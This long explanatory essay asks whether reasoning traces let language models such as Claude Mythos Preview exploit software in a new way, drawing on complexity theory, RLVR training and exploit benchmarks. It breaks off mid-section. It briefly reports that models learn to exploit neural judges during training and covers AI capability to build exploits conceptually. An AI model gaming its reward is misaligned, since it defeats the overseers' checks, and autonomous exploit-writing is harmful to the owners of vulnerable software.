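# Do reasoning traces give language models a different kind of ability to exploit software?

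## What next-token prediction, reasoning traces and exploits are

Large language models are programs that generate text. Since about 2024, developers have trained many of them, known as reasoning models, to write out some working before they answer. Over the same period, language models have become much better at computer security, and in particular at writing exploits, which are working methods for using a flaw in software to make it do something it should forbid. Many commentators have concluded that the reasoning explains the improvement. They say that newer models reason through a problem step by step, whereas older ones "just predicted the next word", and they treat working exploits as proof.

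The claim spread after April 7, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it released only to selected partners because of its security capabilities. *5 Takes on Mythos*, a policy essay, argued that the model should "put to rest" the idea that AI is "glorified autocomplete", because Mythos had found flaws that no human had documented. A security executive at Presidio wrote in TechRadar's *AI is having its "Ford T" moment* that Mythos "isn't guessing; it is reasoning". SC Media's *Inside Mythos* compared it to a veteran security researcher.

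Anthropic's own account is narrower. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities, which followed from general improvements in three areas, "code, reasoning, and autonomy". Their phrase "qualitative difference" appears in a passage about a flaw in a video library that human reviewers and fuzzers (programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes) had missed since 2010, and it contrasts language models with those earlier methods. The TechRadar sentence draws the same contrast, since it describes fuzzers as guessing. Neither passage compares a reasoning model with an earlier language model, which is the comparison needed to support the popular claim.

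"Reasoning-trace execution" is not an established name for any architecture. The nearest established term, "execution trace", belongs to a different subject and means a record of what a program did as it ran. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) used such records as training data so that a model would learn from the behaviour of code as well as from its text.

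### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, fragments of text about the length of a word. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of arithmetic operations with numerical settings (the weights) fixed by training. In one run of the network, called a forward pass, it takes in all the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The slides *From Conventional LLMs to Reasoning Models to Agents* (Raschka, 2026) use the example prompt "The capital of Germany is". For this prompt, the token for "Berlin" might get a probability of 0.95, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

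The surrounding software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This draw is called sampling. It is the reason the same question can get different answers on different days, and the reason it makes sense to give a model several attempts at a hard problem. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the individual draws:

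P(reply) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

### What people mean by "next-token prediction"

Sometimes the phrase refers only to the output format just described. In that sense it applies to nearly every chatbot, including reasoning models, so it tells us little. A model that writes one token at a time can still take later tokens into account in its computation. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) compares this to a driver who has to take turns one at a time but may know the destination. The essay also cites work at Anthropic on a model writing rhymed verse. Researchers found a representation of the upcoming rhyme inside the network before the end of the line, and could change what the model wrote by altering that representation.

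The phrase can also mean the pretraining objective, the goal of the first and longest stage of training. Developers split existing text into pairs, each made up of a stretch of text and the token that follows it, such as "The cat sat" and "on". The network assigns a probability p to the true next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the penalty −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. This happens tens of trillions of times. A good guess at what follows "Nine plus nine makes" requires either doing the arithmetic or having memorized the answer. In this second sense, "next-token prediction" accurately describes pretraining, but it only partly explains how any current assistant got its weights, because further training follows.

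"Next-token prediction" can also mean imitation, the idea that a model reproduces what a person would probably have written and so can only rearrange what people already know. This meaning is what makes "just next-token prediction" dismissive. A model fresh from pretraining does largely imitate, but writers disagree about whether later training ends the imitation. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* argues that once a model has gone through reinforcement learning, it is not trying to predict any specific token in any meaningful sense. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe the same training as tuning a model on a selection of its own output, and insist that only the probability distribution has changed.

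Both descriptions of the mechanics are correct. The disagreement is over whether to call a model's output distribution a "prediction" after reinforcement learning has changed it. One decent reason not to is that a prediction must be of something, and during reinforcement learning there is usually no existing text for the output to match. But this concerns only the word, since a model could stop predicting in this sense and still rely on habits it learned in pretraining. Prediction and reinforcement learning can also overlap, since *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) turns next-token prediction into a reasoning task by rewarding a model for working out what comes next in ordinary text.

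### Reasoning traces and how training shapes them

Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers that add up to 13 and multiply to 36. A model that must answer immediately has to choose the first number in a single forward pass. A reasoning model first writes something like: "6 and 7 add up to 13, but their product is 42, which is too large. 5 and 8 give 40, still too large. 4 and 9 give 36." Then it answers 4 and 9.

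The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is everything the model produces before the answer. The model produces it token by token, exactly as it produces other text. Once the trace contains the failed product, 42, that number is in the input to every later forward pass, so later computation can build on it. Ronacher (2026) writes in *What Is Reasoning* that traces "really are just text". Special marker tokens separate the trace from the answer, and software uses them to send the trace to a separate stream, which many companies hide from users. Text can also partly control the amount of reasoning. In OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS models, Ronacher notes, a line in the instructions sets the reasoning effort to "low" or some other level, and training has taught the model to respond accordingly.

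The term "reasoning trace" is contested. In ordinary use, as John Pavlus describes it in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. A model can write text before its answer without reasoning in this sense. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore prefer "intermediate tokens" or "derivational trace" because, they argue, "reasoning" assumes what researchers have yet to show. "Reasoning trace" is still the common term, and it is safest to read it as a label for the text that implies nothing about what the text does.

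Models learn to write useful traces mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For the number puzzle, training would go roughly as follows.

1. The model makes, say, eight attempts, each a trace followed by an answer.
2. A small checking program adds and multiplies the two numbers in each answer, and gives a reward of 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if they don't.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the rewarded attempts become more probable and the others less so. In a simple version each attempt counts in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
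4. The cycle repeats over a large stock of problems.

The checker does not examine the trace, so an attempt that reaches 4 and 9 through false arithmetic earns the same reward as one with no mistakes. This is why Kambhampati and colleagues stress that this training comes "with no guarantees of trace correctness".

If all eight attempts fail, every weight in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing. The model therefore has to succeed now and then before RLVR can make it succeed often. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay that draws on its author's experience of training models, names this as a main practical obstacle, along with the labour of building the training environments. Developers usually deal with the failures by first training the model on ready-made traces. RLVR also needs problems with checkable answers, and *Reinforcement Pre-Training* identifies their scarcity as the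 method's chief limit. Such problems are less scarce in software than in most fields, because developers can run a program and compare its behaviour with what it should do.

*How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, by Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, examines theoretically why adding reinforcement learning after pretraining achieves more than pretraining alone. It studies a model trained by next-token prediction on a mixture of short and long chains of thought for a single task, such as telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and analyses how reinforcement learning then improves the model. This toy setting is far simpler than browsers and operating systems, but the analysis supports treating the two stages as separate influences on a model's ability.

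### From trace to agent

So far the model has checked its own arithmetic, and it might make a mistake. With a tool, it could instead write a one-line program that tries every pair of numbers adding up to 13. Other software runs the program and returns the result, and the model reads "4 and 9" and replies. A model that works in a loop of writing, calling a tool and reading the result is called an agent. The software around it, which supplies tools, memory, prompts and limits, is called the harness, or scaffold. Raschka distinguishes three things that people conflate in casual discussion: the conventional model, the reasoning model, and the model in an agent harness.

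The security work on Mythos Preview belongs to the last of these. Carlini and colleagues placed the model in an isolated container with a program and its source code, and asked it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model reads the code, writes down a suspected vulnerability, runs the program to confirm or reject it, and repeats this as often as necessary. Another copy of the model then reviews the report and screens out trivial findings. This process closely resembles the guessing, checking and revising in the puzzle, except that the model tests each guess by running a real program instead of relying on its own text. Any success is therefore partly due to this setup.

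### Four things that can differ between an older and a newer model

*Architecture* is how many layers a network has and how data pass through them. A redesign might let a single forward pass do more. For instance, *Reasoning Depth, Not Model Scale* speculates that Mythos depends on recurrent depth, in which data go through the same layers several times. Reasoning itself does not require a new architecture. Kambhampati and colleagues write that the architecture of a model trained with RLVR is "still the same as that of any other LLM".

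*Training* changes a model's weights and can leave its architecture unchanged. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* attributes most of the gain in exploit ability to training, based on a strong suspicion that rivals have base models of that size but lack Anthropic's cyberattack environments and data. That suspicion comes from experience with other models, not from knowledge of Anthropic's methods, and it seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train for these abilities. The two accounts may be closer than they look, since training on general programming probably teaches a good deal of what exploitation requires.

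*Computation per task* can grow without any change to the weights, through longer traces, longer agent runs or more attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute ran several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The models kept getting further as the budget rose. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ only because one test used more computation.

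*Tools* include everything the harness supplies, including the selection of which part of a program the model sees. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports a claim by the security firm AISLE that cheaper models can recover much of the same analysis if the scaffold first narrows the search and provides a small, relevant piece of code.

The reasoning trace overlaps with all four items on this list, so it is not counted separately. Training teaches the model to write the trace, generating each token takes computation, and an agent often works out its next tool call there. "Reasoning made the difference" might therefore mean that the training improved, that the model wrote more, or that the content of the trace helped. Simply comparing last year's model with this year's cannot distinguish between these explanations.

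### From a flaw to an exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone break a program's security rules. The road from there to an actual break has several stages, which go by various names but look broadly like this:

- **Finding** the flaw, in code that may run to millions of lines.
- **Triggering** it, with an input that makes the program misbehave. Such an input is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and within reach, and no more.
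- **Gaining a limited capability**, such as reading or altering some data that ought to be off limits. Security researchers call this a primitive.
- **Combining capabilities into control**, up to running code of the attacker's choice. Sometimes this means joining several flaws, each minor by itself.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that an attacker needs the whole sequence, but finding a flaw doesn't always lead to a working exploit. The flaw in the video library could crash the program, but Carlini and colleagues judged that it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Mythos Preview also found a serious flaw in software that runs virtual machines and failed to build a functional exploit from it. The Presidio executive in TechRadar estimates that finding a flaw is only about a tenth of the work. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement,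 but it suggests that specialists have traditionally spent most of their time on the other stages.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that every model in one set of tests could trigger the flaws it was given, but only the more recent models got any further. A single score for "hacking" would have hidden this difference.

The tests come from ExploitBench, a benchmark by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley. It gives the model a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch that repairs the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Across 41 such flaws, all now fixed in the real product, the benchmark checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flaw to fully controlling the engine's process. Programs do all the scoring. They score the lower tiers by comparing results on the flawed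 and repaired versions, and the higher tiers by repeating the test under changed conditions so that a memorised answer fails.

Tests of finding flaws have a different weakness, called contamination, because a model may have read about a known flaw during training. Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to undiscovered flaws, which no training text can describe, although it can describe many similar ones. A model that can describe an exploit may also be unable to produce one. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, AISLE's researchers tested how well models reasoned about exploits and explicitly did not test whether the models could create them, so their result is evidence about the early stages but not the later ones.

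### What "qualitatively different" could mean

A newer model might be able to *compute something the older one cannot*. A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so some problems with many dependent steps may not fit into it, whereas a model that writes down intermediate results can spread the steps over many passes. This is a mathematical claim, so settling it takes a proof about an architecture and the number of steps it may use, and benchmarks cannot replace that proof. The claim also complicates the popular story because it separates models that write first from models that answer at once, and older models could write first too, often after a user added "Let's think step by step" to the question.

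A more practical claim concerns reach: the newer model *solves tasks at which the older one fails at any affordable number of attempts*. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a success rate of one in a thousand looks hopeless in a single attempt and has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a thousand. Since nobody knows p, testers make n attempts, count the c correct ones and use the estimate in the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*:

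estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent. The word "affordable" matters a lot in this definition because a success rate of one in a thousand is a real capability only for someone who can pay for the thousand attempts and check them automatically. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, but very rarely. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

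The newer model might instead *work by a different procedure*. One model could answer 4 and 9 because it has seen the puzzle before, another because it tried pairs until one fitted, and a third because it solved x² − 13x + 36 = 0. All three would be right, so counting correct answers can't distinguish them. Reading the trace helps less than one would hope because, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, text that looks like scratch work need not serve the purpose that scratch work serves for a person. Looking inside the network, or altering the trace to see whether the answer changes, gives better evidence.

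"It isn't guessing; it is reasoning" is a claim about how a model produces its output, but the evidence usually given for it, a count of flaws and exploits, only shows what the model can do. *5 Takes on Mythos* partly concedes this in a footnote, which allows that language models are, in a sense, "deep down, just pattern-matching" and adds a hunch that the same is true of most human thought.

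## The case that reasoning traces make a difference in kind

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) calls reasoning models a "fundamental shift" in how language models approach complex problems. The best argument for this view begins with a limit on what a neural network can compute before it has to answer. The argument also requires that reinforcement learning has taught models to get past this limit, and that the limit matters for writing exploits. The mathematics behind the limit is strong, but the evidence for the other two claims is thinner.

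### How much fits into one forward pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each position in the text, a layer can use what the layer below produced at that position and earlier ones. The model processes all positions at the same time, so a longer text adds parallel work but no layers. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that the largest current models probably have around 100 layers. If each step of a problem needs the result of the one before, the whole sequence has to fit into those layers.

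Many long problems don't have this structure. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a light switch. If the switch starts in the off position, it is on after a thousand possible flips only if the number of actual flips is odd, and a network can count them all at once.

Following values through a series of swaps is harder. Suppose a program stores the numbers 1 to 5 in five variables and then runs four lines of code:

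| Line | Operation | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | swap a and c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | swap c and e | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | swap b and d | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | swap a and e | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The number 3 ends up in e. Counting swaps would not reveal this, because exchanging the first two lines would leave the 3 in a. Order is only part of the difficulty. It matters just as much with four variables, but there is a shortcut for four that needs only a fixed number of layers for a list of any length. Nobody knows of one for five or more variables. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, a 2025 study of permutation tracking, explains that theorists concentrate on this case because any other state-tracking task in the same family can be converted into it. Merrill and colleagues show that more familiar tasks, such as evaluating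 Python code and following chess moves written as pairs of squares, contain the same puzzle.

Merging the lines in pairs is faster than going line by line. Lines 1 and 2 combine into a single rearrangement while lines 3 and 4 combine into another, and then those two results combine. A list of 1,024 swaps takes only ten rounds this way. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

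### What written steps add

Theorists state the limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. One forward pass falls into a class called TC⁰, which contains circuits of fixed depth and moderate size whose gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. The swap problem is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

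Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what changes when a transformer can write t(n) tokens before it answers an input of n tokens. Their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. The left half means that this set includes every problem a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in t(n) steps. The proof uses a transformer that writes one token per step of the machine. Each token records what has just changed, and later forward passes reconstruct the machine's memory from those records. The right half means that the set excludes problems that need much more memory than the trace has room for. The benefit therefore depends on how fast the trace grows with the input.

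| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to n | Every problem of tracking a fixed set of states, including the swaps |
| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | With all such powers allowed, exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different proof. In their proof each token holds the output of one gate, so T tokens are enough to compute any circuit of T gates, however deep it is. This works because the model takes each token it writes as input to its first layer, so the next pass can start from a value that took many layers to compute and still use all its layers. For the swaps, the trace could be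 the table above. Each row depends only on the previous row and one line of code, so a shallow network can produce it.

Both proofs idealise the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text length. Their constructions also spread attention evenly over the best-matching positions and use a slightly generalised form of normalisation, the step that rescales values between layers. Li and colleagues fix the precision, as real hardware does, but allow a different set of weights for each input length.

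The separation between answering at once and writing first also depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. Merrill and colleagues note that no problem solvable in polynomial time has been proved to lie outside TC⁰. If the two classes were the same, some network of fixed depth could handle swap lists of any length without writing first. Li and colleagues avoid the conjecture in one version of their result. With fixed precision, a single pass falls into a weaker class, AC⁰, which provably excludes the problem of deciding whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. The drawback is that the transformer modeled in this version cannot count over long inputs.

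Experiments with small networks fit the theory well. Li and colleagues trained transformers to say where one of five objects ends up. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 per cent, the same as guessing. The researchers also trained networks on the same intermediate results as targets, but didn't let them write the results down before answering. Those networks did worse than the ones that could write, which suggests that written steps do more than give the network extra information to learn from.

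In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many operations networks could follow in a single pass on a closely related problem with 60 possible answers. Networks with two layers could follow about the first 8 operations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Networks that wrote down every intermediate result in a trace solved the problem, while those that skipped some did no better than guessing.

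He and colleagues also state a theorem that no fixed-depth computation does better than guessing on long random inputs to this problem. That would be much stronger than a worst-case result, which only guarantees that such a computation fails on some inputs. But proving it would show that the problem is outside TC⁰, so at the precision assumed in the main text, the theorem must depend on the same conjecture.

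More attempts may be a poor substitute for a longer trace. *Let Me Think!* (2025) claims in its subtitle that a long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones. Its argument relies on the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, another problem that theorists believe is outside TC⁰. If something similar holds for practical tasks, a thousand short attempts by an older model would not make up for its inability to sustain a long one.

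### Older models can write too

Older models could also write out steps before answering, so the theorems don't separate them from newer ones. *Show Your Work* (2021), published years before the first commercial reasoning models, found that language models predicted the output of short Python programs better when they first wrote out each program's execution. The programs used small integers, loops and if-statements. Astral Codex Ten describes questions that needed more than 100 layers as hopeless until 2024, when models began to use a scratchpad. That date is reasonable only for products trained to work this way.

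Reinforcement learning doesn't change this limit either. The theorems of He and colleagues hold however a transformer is trained, so training can change what a model writes but cannot make a single pass deeper. A developer who wants more depth without more text has to change the architecture, for instance by running the same layers several times. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that repeating a block of layers about log n times is enough for the swap problem, whereas the number of written steps has to grow faster than log n.

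The same paper suggests the limit is less severe for inputs of ordinary size. The theorems concern inputs that grow without bound, but a real program has a fixed length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a transformer with 32 layers can track a fixed set of states through 107 steps, and one with 80 layers through about 440,000. These figures are guaranteed minimums, and a trained network can exceed them, as the eight-layer networks that followed about 110 operations did. By these figures, a large model could in principle follow almost any realistic swap list without writing anything.

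A network often learns to do much less than it can in principle. Merrill and Sabharwal say in their 2023 paper that their upper limits apply to anything a transformer might learn, but that proving suitable weights exist doesn't mean training will find them. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks without a trace got only a quarter of the answers right on long inputs for one task, even though a fixed-depth solution exists.

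Traces don't remove this gap. He and colleagues also described the 60-answer problem in words, as repeated rotations of an object, and gave it to the openly available Qwen3 reasoning models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and no limit on how much it could write, got 62 per cent right for four rotations and 29 per cent for eight. On longer lists of rotations, no model in the test got more than 7.5 per cent. Yet a model could solve the problem by writing one line per rotation, and the prompt included the result of every possible rotation. So a model can have everything the theorem requires and still fail at the task. Applying the theorems to real models therefore requires evidence that training has taught them to use their traces well.

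### Training on results instead of resemblance

Pretraining rewards a model for matching existing text, including its mistakes. If three authors in ten get a certain sum wrong, then a perfect predictor of their writing will also get it wrong three times in ten. RLVR, the training on automatically checked answers described earlier, maximises a different quantity:

expected reward = Σ P(reply) × reward(reply)

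The sum runs over all the replies the model could give. It is highest when the model always succeeds, whether or not anyone has ever written a similar reply. This is the basis for saying that a reasoning model no longer imitates, because its training favours any reply that succeeds.

The change of objective also helps explain how a model learns to use the extra computation that writing allows. Tsilivis and colleagues show that when worked-out solutions are rare in the training text, next-token prediction alone needs extreme amounts of data or computation to learn their odd-or-even task. When reinforcement learning is added, the model learns to generalise, and its answers get longer as it learns.

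A simplified calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a pretrained model writes out its working in one attempt out of 20 and is then always right. In the other 19 it guesses and is right half the time. If developers keep only the correct attempts and train the model to reproduce them, the odds of written working double, from 1:19 to 2:19. After five such rounds the odds are 32:19, so the model writes out its working more often than not, without having been told that working helps.

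DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is an early and openly documented case at full scale. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual stage of training on human-written example answers. It used a short template to prompt the model to reason before answering. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek checked mathematics answers with rules and code with test cases. It avoided using another neural network as a judge because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

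For each question the model produced 16 attempts. The training program weighted them as in the number puzzle, except that it also divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which made rare successes count for more. If one attempt in 16 is right, it gets a weight of about +3.9, compared with +1 for each correct attempt when half succeed. The program also applied a small penalty for differences from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so large changes could still build up over the 10,400 steps of training.

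The model's average accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Newer models have long since passed these scores, but the experiment is still useful because the architecture stayed the same while training changed the weights and, with them, the length of the traces. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer traces and how much from better content.

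The traces also moved away from ordinary human writing. R1-Zero's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which DeepSeek attributed to the two languages dominating its pretraining data. When DeepSeek later added a reward for sticking to one language, performance fell slightly. The drop is modest but direct evidence that the training had favoured text that improved performance over text that people would prefer to read.

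Other details in the same paper weaken the contrast between imitation and success. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the model had seen a significant volume of reasoning text, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning as picking out and improving good solutions from candidates that the pretrained model could already generate. The pass@k comparisons between base and trained models test whether training did more than make existing abilities reliable.

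Imitation also improved performance more than one might expect. While developing DeepSeek-R1, the company trained an intermediate version on a few thousand worked traces before applying reinforcement learning to it. That version scored 59.0 per cent on AIME, well below R1-Zero but far above the 15.6 per cent at which R1-Zero had started. DeepSeek also passed R1's abilities on to smaller models by training them on R1's output. Reinforcement learning may be a good way to discover useful traces, but once they exist, a model can learn a great deal from them by predicting the next token.

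### From mathematics to exploits

None of these experiments involved exploits, so the last part of the argument is an analogy to exploit development. To turn a flaw into control of a program, an exploit developer has to know what state the program will be in after a long series of operations, and has to form and test guesses about how it will respond. Most plans fail, so the developer also has to notice the failures and change course.

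The need to follow program state is the best supported of these links. *Debugging code world models* (2026) expresses the swap problem as Python assignments to five variables to test whether models that simulate running code can track values over long stretches. Real software is harder in at least one respect. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) points out that real code keeps introducing new variables and scopes (regions in which a name is valid), so the amount to remember can grow with the program. The swap problem never has more than five values to follow. Success on it would therefore be weak evidence that a model can follow a browser's state, though failure would still be a bad sign.

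Noticing and retrying failed steps can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long exploit. If an exploit takes ten steps and each works 80 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 11 per cent of the time without any chance to correct mistakes. If the model notices each failure and gets one more try, each step succeeds 96 per cent of the time and the whole sequence about 66 per cent. A model that learned to check its work as R1-Zero did could therefore improve much more on long tasks than on individual steps. This supports the affirmative case, since it explains how better reasoning could suddenly produce working exploits. However, an apparently sudden jump could also come from gradual improvement, without any new kind of ability.

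Evidence on whether reasoning models drop failed plans is mixed. Marjanović and Patel found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to "ruminate", returning to formulations of a problem it had already explored instead of looking for new ones. They also found that its performance could fall when it reasoned beyond a certain length. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and later training may have reduced the problem. Still, the findings show that rewarding correct answers doesn't automatically teach a model when to give up on an idea.

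Exploit development suits RLVR in one way, because a program can check whether an exploit works. But software tasks can take a long time to check. DeepSeek wrote that it had not applied reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering for this reason, and that R1 was consequently not much better than its predecessor on software engineering benchmarks. The big gains were in mathematics and competition programming, where checking is quick. So the best-documented part of the argument from training comes from fields quite different from exploitation, and R1 couldn't use tools.

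Tools also make the theorems less relevant to exploiting software. An agent that needs to know the value of a variable after a thousand operations can run the program and look. Even without a separate reasoning trace, the agent's commands, their results and the exploit code it writes token by token all go into later forward passes. An older model working as an agent therefore never had to answer in a single pass, and the strict limit applies only to single-pass answers. A trained reasoning trace could still help it choose what to try next, but that would be a learned skill, which the theorems do not cover.

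## The case that a reasoning model is still a next-token predictor

Writing a reasoning trace may be a skill learned in training, but a sceptic can ask how much of that skill the model had before reinforcement learning. On the sceptical view, a reasoning model does what its predecessor did and succeeds more often. Kambhampati and colleagues hold that only the probability distribution has changed, and they apply this view even to the well-known moment when one of DeepSeek's models wrote "aha" in the middle of a solution. A person might say "aha" because something has just changed in their mind, whereas the model's next forward pass differs from the one before only in having one more token as input.

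Raschka makes the point about format without the scepticism. In an article on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, he writes that a reasoning model "still generates one token at a time" and that the intermediate steps serve as extra computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, makes the bluntest claim about training: "RL sharpens. It does not expand." Raschka's statement follows from elementary probability, but the claim about sharpening has to be tested with experiments, and their results conflict.

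### What the chain rule proves

The product formula given earlier for the probability of a reply is a case of the chain rule of probability, which holds for every source of text, including people. For any such source, the next-token probabilities are

p(token | text so far) = P(texts that begin with the text so far, then the token) / P(texts that begin with the text so far)

Multiply these fractions along a text and each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the probability of the whole text.

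Suppose a mathematician is asked for two numbers that add up to 13 and multiply to 36. She answers "4 and 9" 60 per cent of the time, "9 and 4" 30 per cent of the time and, mistakenly, "6 and 7" the other 10 per cent. A next-token predictor can reproduce these probabilities exactly, even if she solved the problem before speaking. It starts with 4, 9 or 6 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and every later token is then certain, so the probability of "4 and 9" is 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6.

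The sceptics are right that a reasoning model is still a next-token predictor. A reasoning trace is a series of next-token draws whatever it contains, and reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of those draws without changing the process. But any text can be described with next-token probabilities, including what an expert exploit developer types, so the description doesn't limit what a model can do. A model that matched the expert's probabilities would write the same exploits. Any limit has to come from elsewhere, such as how much the network can compute in each forward pass or what it learned in training.

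### Better odds, taken literally

The claim that training only improves the odds has an exact version. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, considers idealised training that maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the base model gets a problem right with probability w, the trained model gets it right with probability

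w·e^β / (w·e^β + 1 − w)

where β is larger when reward counts for more relative to the penalty. In other words, training multiplies the odds of success by e^β. With w = 0.02 the odds are 1 to 49. If e^β is 150, they become 150 to 49, a success rate of about 75 per cent. All correct replies gain by the same factor, so the trained model writes the same correct solutions as before, in the same proportions, and makes fewer mistakes.

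If w is zero, it stays zero. But a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so w is rarely exactly zero, and the formula would allow training to turn a one-in-a-million success into a routine one. It would then be true that training only reweights what was already there, but this would hardly matter to anyone using the model.

Real training falls short of this ideal because it learns from samples. If the model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and each group has 16 attempts, only about one group in 60,000 will contain a success. The other groups give no signal, as in the number puzzle when all eight attempts failed. Researchers therefore need to test how rare a success can be before training no longer finds it.

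### Counting what a model can reach

The measure for this is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Testers estimate it as the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain a success. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true pass@k. Using the observed success rate as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a figure that is too low on average. In the earlier example of two successes in ten attempts, with k = 3, the formula gives 49 per cent, while the unbiased estimate is 53 per cent.

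Training could make a model more reliable on some tasks while leaving it unable to solve others that it could solve before. Suppose a base model can solve 90 per cent of the tasks in a test, each with a probability of 0.02 per attempt. After training, it solves 60 per cent of the tasks with a probability of 0.9 per attempt and never solves the others.

| Attempts per task | Base model | Trained model |
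|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 54% |
| 10 | 16% | 60% |
| 55 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 78% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 60% |

The trained model is 30 times better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model solves more tasks when each model gets 55 or more attempts. On a task that both can solve, the base model needs 50 attempts on average to succeed, while the trained model needs about one.

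The calculation has to be done separately for each task. The trained model's average success rate is 54 per cent, and using that average in the formula would give almost 100 per cent at k = 100, because that would mean assuming a 54 per cent success rate even on tasks that the model never solves.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and compared each with a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero was. They gave both versions the same prompt, let them write up to 16,384 tokens, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems, from school word problems to AIME. They also tested programming, on LiveCodeBench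 and two simpler sets, and mathematics problems with images.

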